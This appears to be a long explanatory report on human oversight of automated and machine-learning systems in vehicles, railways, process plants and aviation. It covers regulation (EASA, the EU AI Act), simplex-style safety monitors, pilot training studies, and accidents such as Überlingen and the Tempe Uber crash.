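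May Mobility, which works with American transit authorities, runs some vehicles with no employees on board. Its remote staff can suggest or approve a driving choice but cannot steer. They take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, according to the company's letter. May Mobility would not disclose how many vehicles each person supports or describe any incidents in which remote assistance played a part.

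A full-sized bus would be harder to support remotely than a taxi. A bus driver also helps passengers who fall, need a ramp or feel threatened, and a remote agent can do little more than talk to them and send help. If a bus with 40 people on board stops on a fast road, many of them may call the control centre at once. The operating company would therefore need enough staff to handle passengers' calls as well as vehicle problems, and someone close enough to reach the bus.

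## What changes when the automation is machine learning?

Driverless taxis already depend on machine learning to recognise their surroundings. Trains, airliners and process plants use it much less, mostly in trials or in jobs where conventional equipment can intervene. Backing up a learned system is harder for a person in one important way, because nobody can give them a complete description of what it will do. Engineers can put a simple conventional safety system around it, but this works much better when the software controls equipment than when it has to recognise things.

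### Where it is in use

In early 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let software trained by reinforcement learning operate the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. In reinforcement learning, as EASA explains, a program practises in an environment and adjusts itself according to rewards and penalties. Operators had previously worked the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the column well enough. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in March 2023, and the companies reported that it used about 40% less steam than manual control. In late 2025, Yokogawa announced that several controllers of the same kind were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

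The operators in Japan know how the column behaves because they controlled it themselves before they began monitoring it. Their successors will not have had that practice, a problem Bainbridge warned about in an earlier generation of automated plants.

On trains, camera systems mostly warn a driver. In January 2023, Israel Railways ordered ten such systems from Rail Vision, whose software looks for people, vehicles and other obstacles on the track ahead. Alstom went further in late 2022, demonstrating a shunting locomotive in a Dutch freight yard that drove itself and looked for obstacles while staff on board supervised.

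Machine learning is much easier to introduce on slow trains. At 200 km/h a train needs about 1.5 km to stop, and a person at that distance is only about four pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 20-degree view. At 25 km/h the train needs about 24 metres to stop, and a person at that distance is nearly 240 pixels wide.

Airbus (2026) says it began researching image recognition for taxiing, take-off and landing in 2018. Its research subsidiary UpNext later spent three years on Optimate, which tested automated taxiing. FlightGlobal reports that the project used a truck fitted with a full A350 cockpit, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Aerospace America, the software is meant to keep aircraft on the taxiway and stop them from crossing a runway in front of other traffic. The project had finished by October 2026, after 500 hours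 of testing on the tarmac, as Comoglio (2026) reports in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*.

Those hours can show that the idea works, but not that it is reliable enough for airline service. When a system runs without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true hourly failure rate is below three divided by the number of hours it ran. So even if Optimate made no dangerous error in 500 hours, its true rate could be as high as one in about 170 hours. The usual limit for a major failure on an airliner is one in 100,000 hours.

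Landing by camera is further off. Airbus describes its system as a research project "far from commercial certification". The cameras would locate the aircraft without satellite signals or airport equipment, so they could help a crew facing false navigation signals. In that role, the learned system would be a backup for conventional ones. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists several other uses that would assist people, including spotting debris on runways and helping engineers inspect aircraft.

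### What is harder for the person watching

MCAS on the 737 MAX followed a short list of written conditions, so a pilot who knew them could have predicted when it would push the nose down again. An image-recognition network may instead have millions of numerical settings, adjusted automatically during training, with no list of conditions for a driver or pilot to learn.

EASA wants developers to define an operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The human backup can learn these conditions, but it can be hard to judge when they are met. A train driver may know that an obstacle detector is not approved for heavy snow and still be unsure when the snow has become heavy.

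A learned system can also be wrong without any fault that would set off an alarm. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, got no warning from the car until 0.2 seconds before impact.

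Conventional systems fail silently too, as the stuck gauge at Buncefield did. Engineers often deal with this by comparing two channels and raising an alarm when they disagree. That works badly for a learned system if the second channel is a copy of the first, because both will make the same errors on the same picture. Two networks trained separately on similar pictures may also make some of the same errors.

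#### Why a confidence score can mislead

Many neural networks attach a confidence score to each answer. A person who checks only the low-scoring answers will miss any errors among the high-scoring ones. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 pictures. It gives 1,000 of them a low score, and 20% of those answers are wrong. It gives the other 9,000 a high score, and 1% of those are wrong. The person misses 90 of the 290 errors. If the first snow of winter raises the error rate among the high-scoring answers to 5%, the person misses 450 errors, even though the number of pictures to check may not have risen.

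The scores can go wrong like this because of how a network calculates them. It first produces a raw number, *z*, for each possible answer, then usually converts these into percentages:

confidence in answer *k* = e^(z_k) ÷ sum of e^(z_j) over all answers *j*

With two possible answers, a gap of 2 between the raw numbers gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The formula doesn't measure whether the input resembles the training data. Matthias Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that, for a common type of network, making almost any input extreme enough pushes the confidence towards 100%. Real pictures are rarely that extreme, but the proof shows that an unfamiliar input can still produce high confidence.

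Developers can partly correct a model's confidence scores. Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017) found that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident and that a simple adjustment fixed much of the problem. But they made and tested the adjustment on similar data, so it offers little assurance that the scores will be reliable when conditions change, such as at the first snow.

#### When an update changes the system

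People who work with an automated system gradually learn where it makes mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested this in an experiment in which people decided whether to accept a computer's advice. An update that made the advice more accurate could still make the person and computer perform worse together if it introduced errors in cases where the old version had been reliable.

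Updates to conventional software can do the same, but its engineers can list what they changed. Retraining a network to recognise cyclists better may slightly alter how it responds to everything else. EASA's draft rules address part of this problem. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they would forbid certified systems from learning during operation and require developers to make updates through a controlled, documented process. The system would then stay the same between updates, but somebody would still have to work out what each update means for its users.

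### Putting a simple system around the learned one

Engineers do not have to verify everything a learned system might do if they can limit the harm it can cause. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a way to do this. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple one can keep it safe, though less efficiently. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a condition from which that controller could not recover.

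For a heated vessel, the monitor could cut off the heat whenever:

current pressure + (fastest possible rise × time needed to stop it) ≥ maximum safe pressure

A monitor that must keep the pressure from exceeding 10 bar has to act at 9.5 bar if the pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar a second and stopping the rise takes five seconds. Engineers can check this rule without knowing why the learned controller let the pressure rise. Like any other shutdown system, the monitor needs its own sensor and its own way of cutting off the heat.

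The learned controller's failure rate still affects how reliable the shutdown must be. In the earlier example of a heated vessel, the control system failed dangerously once in ten years, and the shutdown could fail on at most one demand in ten. If a learned controller failed dangerously once a year, the shutdown could fail on at most one demand in a hundred. A plant with no good estimate of the rate should assume the worse figure and pay for the more reliable shutdown.

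Sha's arrangement also gives the operator time to find out what went wrong, because the simple controller holds the plant steady after the monitor intervenes. In flight, the simple controller must keep the aircraft flying, which is much harder than stopping a taxiing aircraft or cutting off a heater. Learned software is therefore easier to introduce for taxiing than for flight, although stopping is a poor response if the aircraft is already on a runway.

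Railways have had most of this arrangement for decades. If a learned system drove a train, automatic train protection (ATP) would still enforce speed limits and stop signals. But ATP cannot detect people or fallen trees, so the learned system would use cameras to detect them. If a simple program could reliably recognise a person on the track, the learned system would be unnecessary.

Engineers can partly solve the problem with a cruder check, such as radar or lidar that brakes the train for any solid object above a certain size. This will also stop the train for some harmless objects, and every hard stop risks throwing standing passengers to the floor. If engineers make the check less sensitive to avoid this, it will miss some people. For recognition, the human backup may have to remain until designers find a genuinely different way to check the result.

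### What Europe's aviation rules would ask of pilots

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. This table combines its 2024 guidance with EASA (2026), a paper it prepared for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific.

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
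| 1 | Supports the person's perception or decisions | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Has full authority | Monitors from a distance |
| 3B | Has full authority | Has no part in the operation |

Level 2 is the hardest for a human backup. The person has to be able to override any action and has to know when to do so. Designers can provide a switch for the override, but they cannot provide the knowledge of when to use it. The pilots of Qantas 72 had an override in the sense that they could fly by hand, but the first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds. Under the 2024 guidance, the person at Level 2 also remains accountable for the whole operation, as pilots are today.

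EASA limits the damage learned components can do by restricting where manufacturers can use them. It initially excluded them from the two highest assurance levels, which aircraft makers normally need for functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. In conventional designs, an independent backup or monitor can let engineers develop a component to a lower level. EASA ruled out that reduction for learned components, so manufacturers could not avoid the restriction by adding one.

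In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system alerts them, which gives no protection against errors the system does not detect. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the AI system. This resembles Sha's monitor and is probably the better choice when a person would have only seconds to react.

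The draft would also let a system qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it clearly made operations safer overall, unless its failure could be catastrophic. There is a good case for this, because certification has traditionally considered the harm a system does when it fails but not the accidents it prevents.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, for Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has applied its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

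The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. This position would allow Level 1 and rule out much of Level 2.

### The AI Act, machinery and industrial control

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. Some duties are conditional. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, points out that developers must build in constraints the system cannot override, but only "where appropriate".

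Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft or trains covered by their own EU safety laws. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws, which is why EASA is drafting its own rules. This is sensible, since an aircraft cannot safely stop in flight.

The Act applies unevenly to process plants. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention chemical production. A learned controller that saves steam would probably fall outside the high-risk category if separate equipment protects the plant, even though the controller operates valves.

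The EU also postponed these duties in an amendment published on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the two groups of high-risk systems. The table lists the other main rules.

| Rules | Status or date of application |
|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
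| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposed |
| International guidance on AI in industrial control | Published December 2025, voluntary |

The Machinery Regulation will reach factories first. It will require an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The control system must also keep a machine within its defined task and space, whatever the machine has learned. A supervisor must be able to stop and restart an autonomous mobile machine remotely, or move it to a safe position. The regulation thus relies mainly on technical limits, as existing robot standards do with fences and scanners. It gives the supervisor only a few simple actions.

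*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in countries including Australia, Britain and Germany. It covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment. It advises companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions and not to leave those decisions to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It also warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Operators who follow this advice will have to pay for manual practice that the AI was partly meant to make unnecessary.

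### Can people do what the rules expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan compared the human role set out in 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for them.

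Green was writing about decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, where an official may never learn that a decision was wrong. A pilot or plant operator has more training and usually sees the results sooner. Airline crews catch about half of their own mistakes with automation, so they are at least partly able to oversee it.

His criticism fits Article 14's provision on automation bias much better. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid could make mistakes, and they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. So telling people about the bias is unlikely to be enough.

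Green would require an organisation to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. Aviation already does something similar in places, as when EASA asked for evidence on flying alone in the cruise. Its 2026 paper also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". Asking this would answer much of Green's objection if EASA insists on experimental evidence in reply, but not if it accepts a written assurance that pilots will monitor the system.

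The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned with what happens after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if they had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her main examples is Air France 447, and the dispute over how far to blame the controller at Urda raises the same issue.

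After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver bore some blame, because somebody watching the road might have seen Herzberg in time. But Uber had given one person the job of watching for errors that the car would not report, which people do badly. The NTSB also criticised the company for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failing to deal with automation complacency.

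EASA's Level 2 could repeat this pattern, because a pilot would stay accountable for actions that the AI system chose and carried out. The European Cockpit Association accepts that pilots have "ultimate responsibility", but its position is that they also make every decision. Elish objects to responsibility without that control.

There are still good reasons to keep a person in charge. Someone with the authority to refuse or stop an operation can explain afterwards what they knew, whereas a court or a bereaved family can learn very little from a network's settings. People can also use general knowledge in situations that no designer or training set included. Even without training for that situation, a driver in Taichung would have known not to run into a crane boom. A learned obstacle detector might also have spotted the boom, which ATP could not, so machine learning can fill a gap in conventional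 automation.

These two reasons do not require one person to do both jobs. Someone has to be close enough to the operation, with enough information and time, to deal with the unexpected. The managers who set the staffing and bought the system decided to rely on that person, and they can answer for that decision even when the operator on duty made the last mistake.

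## What makes human backup more dependable?

Organisations can train and equip people to catch failures more reliably, or they can make the job less demanding. Training and better displays have improved performance, though mostly in simulators and soon after training. The better-proven remedies let people operate while a machine guards against their mistakes, or give them more time to act.

### Flying by hand

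Manual flying on ordinary flights is meant to slow the loss of skill that comes from using the autopilot. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding advice to airlines, encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. It recommends that the captain decide when, after considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It warns airlines against requiring automation at all times, and against setting manual-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

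The FAA is right that nobody has established how many hours of manual flying are enough, but without a minimum, pilots can leave the autopilot on even after their airline adopts the policy. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, of whom only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

Hand-flying also seems to keep pilots' minds on the flight. In the same study, pilots were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it.

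It is less clear that practice helps pilots recognise a faulty instrument. The researchers made one altimeter lag behind the true height, and every pilot remarked on the problem. Five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed displays failed together, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, half of them at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, but a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

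Manual flying costs little money, but it makes both pilots busier and adds a small risk to many flights in return for better skills in a rare emergency. It is also harder to arrange for long-haul crews. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest letting these crews fly short routes as well, or switch between long-haul and short-haul flying more often, which would complicate training and rosters.

An airline can use flight data to find where its pilots need practice. At one large airline, 30% of pilots used excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, according to Halldale.

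### Training for surprise

Pilots can master an emergency drill and still have trouble applying it in unfamiliar circumstances. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports a test by Casner, Geven and Williams of 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies were presented as they had been in training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

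Varied practice may make pilots better at handling unexpected failures. In a Dutch experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. Half knew what would fail and repeated each exercise several times. The others got the failures in mixed order, with less warning and changing conditions. All then faced a surprise combination of failures at a different airport. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training.

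Both groups had practised for about half an hour, so the better method took no extra simulator time. The pilots with varied training were slower to identify some failures during practice, so a trainer who judged by that would have chosen the worse method. But the surprise test followed almost immediately, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasts.

Another approach is to teach people to recover from the shock. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots processed information more slowly after a stronger startle. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 airline pilots to take a breath, call out the basic instrument readings, form a theory of the problem and then plan a response. They compared these pilots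 with 12 who had not learned the procedure.

| Share of criteria met, on average | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis of the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The procedure improved decisions but worsened the response in the first few seconds. In one scenario, cargo broke loose and the aircraft's nose pitched up violently. Recordings survived for eight of the pilots who lost control of the pitch. Five of them began calling out readings before they had recovered, although the instructors had told them to fly the aircraft first. A procedure like this is probably better suited to a rail controller whose trains have all stopped than to a pilot close to the ground.

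### Recovering from an upset

Upset-recovery training prepares pilots for an aircraft that has rolled or pitched far outside its normal range. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) tested how well this training transfers to real aircraft. Student pilots received ten hours in the classroom and ten on a desktop flight simulator. In the air, they closed their eyes while a safety pilot put the aircraft into an upset, then opened them and tried to recover.

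In the first round of tests, trained pilots used the controls better but lost no less altitude than untrained ones. The researchers improved the course and tried again with a different aircraft. These are the average altitude losses in feet:

| Starting position | Trained | Untrained | Best seen among safety pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 565 | 728 | 220 |
| Nose high, upright | 331 | 340 | Gained 50 |
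| Nose low, upside down | 949 | 1,069 | 350 |
| Nose high, upside down | 382 | 465 | Gained 30 |

Only the two nose-low differences were statistically significant. The averages exclude 14 attempts in which the safety pilot had to take over, six by trained pilots and eight by untrained ones. Twenty hours of teaching therefore produced a modest improvement, but the students still performed far worse than people with aerobatic experience.

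More expensive equipment did not clearly solve the problem. The FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* describe a later comparison of pilots trained on a desktop simulator with pilots trained in a centrifuge, which reproduces the forces felt in flight. Both groups outperformed untrained pilots, but the difference between the two was less clear. Rogers and colleagues also cite a test by Gawron, who put five groups of airline pilots through eight upsets in a specially modified Learjet. The groups had different amounts of upset training and aerobatic experience, but she found no significant difference in their performance.

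Training for stalls has had more encouraging results. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, gave 40 airline pilots half an hour of practice and found that they improved on nearly every measure of stall recovery. All 40 received some form of training, leaving no untrained group for comparison, so part of the gain may have come from taking the same test twice.

The most dramatic claim is about cadets at United Airlines' flying school. AFM's *US Airline Owned FTO Highlights Significant Benefits from Implementing UPRT Since 2022* (2025) reports that they became more than 400% better at recognising and recovering from upsets. The study compared their results at the start of the programme and at graduation (AIN, 2025). Cadets learn a great deal about flying in that time anyway, and the company that supplies the training benefits from a large figure. Nor does a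 400% improvement in these skills mean that cadets would have a fifth as many accidents.

### Drills for degraded mode

Railways and process plants could apply the same lesson about varied practice. A rail controller who always knows in advance that the exercise is a signalling failure learns the procedure, but not how to recognise when it applies. A better drill would sometimes leave two trains in one section without telling the controller. Instructors could also occasionally give drivers a wrong instruction and see who refuses it.

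Drills take staff off the roster and need realistic simulators, but they let an operator measure failure rates in a way that real operations can't. If drivers accept ten of 100 wrong instructions, the operator can estimate their failure rate at between 5% and 18%. The rate in real operations is probably higher, since people expect trouble in a drill. Even so, a railway would learn far more from this estimate than from waiting for its next serious failure.

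### Showing the limits and warning early

Automation that compensates for a problem without making it obvious can leave people with a sudden emergency. On 19 February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level until it reached the limit of the control it could apply. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. A display of how much the autopilot was correcting could have warned them much earlier.

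John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator in icing conditions with an imperfect decision aid. Pilots who saw a continuous display of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and were more willing to reverse a bad decision than those who knew only its overall reliability. The display has to be accurate, though, and confidence scores from machine-learning systems can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

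Early warning gives people time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a car simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, so a warning timed for the average driver would give the slowest too little time. A shorter warning makes people act faster, but Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given five seconds braked more and checked their mirrors less than those given seven.

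Automation can warn early only if it can predict when it will be unable to continue. A train can give two minutes' warning that it will leave the area equipped for automatic driving, but the computers on Air France 447 could not have predicted that ice was about to block the speed probes. Earlier warnings also bring more false alarms, which teach people to ignore the warnings.

### Returning tasks to people at intervals

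Adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. It can counter complacency by giving people back a task before they become disengaged from it. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards detected significantly more failures than those whose task stayed automated.

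The result is promising because a short spell of work improved the monitoring that followed. But the experiment did not show how long the benefit would last over months of reliable operation. People also make mistakes during their turn, so the method is safest where another system can catch those mistakes, as when a metro driver switches off automatic driving but keeps automatic train protection on.

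### People act and machines catch their errors

Automatic train protection uses this arrangement all the time. People do the varied work, and the machine watches for a few well-defined dangers without getting bored. Airliners have a similar safeguard against collisions, called TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), which is conventional software. It works like this:

1. The equipment sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude.
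2. It tracks each aircraft's distance and closing speed to estimate the time left before they pass.
3. If that time becomes too short, it announces nearby traffic so that the crew can prepare.
4. If the danger continues, it instructs the crew to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would pass. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

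Two airliners closing head-on at a combined 900 knots are nearly nine nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they would meet. The onboard collision-avoidance system does not depend on the controller's radar, so it can catch a controller's mistake as well as a pilot's.

#### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. A single controller in Zurich was working at two screens. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to him.

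| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports descending on a TCAS instruction, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

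The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew kept following the controller's instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction, which was also to descend. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had relied on the controller. German investigators found that the international and airline guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after a similar conflict 17 months earlier.

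In 2003, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, and that the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path once a pilot reports such an instruction.

A machine should have priority over a person when it has better information and a false alarm does little harm. Pilots must follow instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, because these are coordinated with the other aircraft and there is too little time to debate them. A needless instruction usually changes the aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet. In the 737 MAX accidents, by contrast, pilots had to overrule the software because obeying it would have been fatal.

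#### The effect on accidents

Six airline jets were in fatal mid-air collisions over the United States between 1967 and 1986, about one every three years. At that rate there would have been about nine from 1994, when American rules required TCAS on large airliners, to the end of 2024, but there were none. Not all of the improvement is due to TCAS, because radar improved and small aircraft had to carry transponders near busy airports. But traffic also grew, which should have made collisions more frequent.

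The run ended on 29 January 2025, when PSA Airlines flight 5342 and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew received a traffic alert but no instruction to climb or descend. The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, doesn't give such instructions below about 1,000 feet, partly because a descent could send the aircraft into the ground.

Ground-proximity systems guard against another human error, flying a working aircraft into terrain. The first ones measured the height above the ground directly below, so they could miss a steep mountain ahead until very late. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali in Colombia got about 12 seconds' warning. The crew pulled up but left the speed brakes out, and 159 people died. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can give about a minute's warning.

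According to Airbus's accident statistics, the generation of jets that introduced digital navigation displays has a roughly 85% lower rate of fatal crashes into terrain than the previous generation. Those jets also had better navigation, so the terrain warning system accounts for only part of the difference.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. In May 2012, the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia received a warning 38 seconds before the plane hit a mountain. The captain assumed that the terrain map was wrong and switched the warning off. All 45 people on board died. Indonesian investigators calculated that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the warning.

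Some systems now fly the avoidance manoeuvre themselves. In 2009, regulators approved an Airbus A380 autopilot that can follow TCAS instructions, which removes the delay while a startled pilot reacts and the risk of moving the controls the wrong way. The pilots can still take over. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have been able to pull up automatically if they are about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. It activates only at almost the last moment so that it does not interrupt deliberate low flying.

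### Making a quick reaction unnecessary

A driver or operator who has enough time may not need exceptional skill. On a railway, slowing down adds time surprisingly fast, because a slower train takes longer to reach a hazard and also needs less distance to stop:

time to decide = distance ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a driver can see 500 metres of track and the train brakes at 1 metre per second per second.

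| Speed | Time to decide before braking must start | Time to cover 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 4 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 80 km/h | 11 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 50 km/h | 29 seconds | 24 minutes |

Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h gives the driver nearly three times as long to decide and adds three minutes to the trip. So a speed limit after a protection failure, like the one Renfe introduced after Urda, can do more than telling drivers to be careful. The limit works best if the equipment enforces it.

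Plants can give operators more time by leaving spare capacity, as when a fuel depot sets its tank alarm at a lower level, or by filling more slowly. Halving the flow into a vessel doubles the time its operator has to respond. These measures reduce output or require a larger vessel, which may also hold more of a dangerous liquid.

Nuclear engineers have made it a design principle to give operators time to find out what is wrong before they have to act. Many European plants follow a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must handle the first half-hour of an accident without the operators' help. The designers of the American AP1000 reactor aimed for 72 hours, using gravity and natural circulation to move cooling water without pumps.

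An aircraft has fewer options than a train or a factory machine. If it slows down too much it stalls, and circling uses fuel. Some light aircraft have a button that levels the wings and stops a climb or descent, which gives a confused pilot a little time to recover. But level flight is safe only while the aircraft has fuel and working controls, and no mountain is in its path. A few thousand light aircraft can also land themselves in an emergency.
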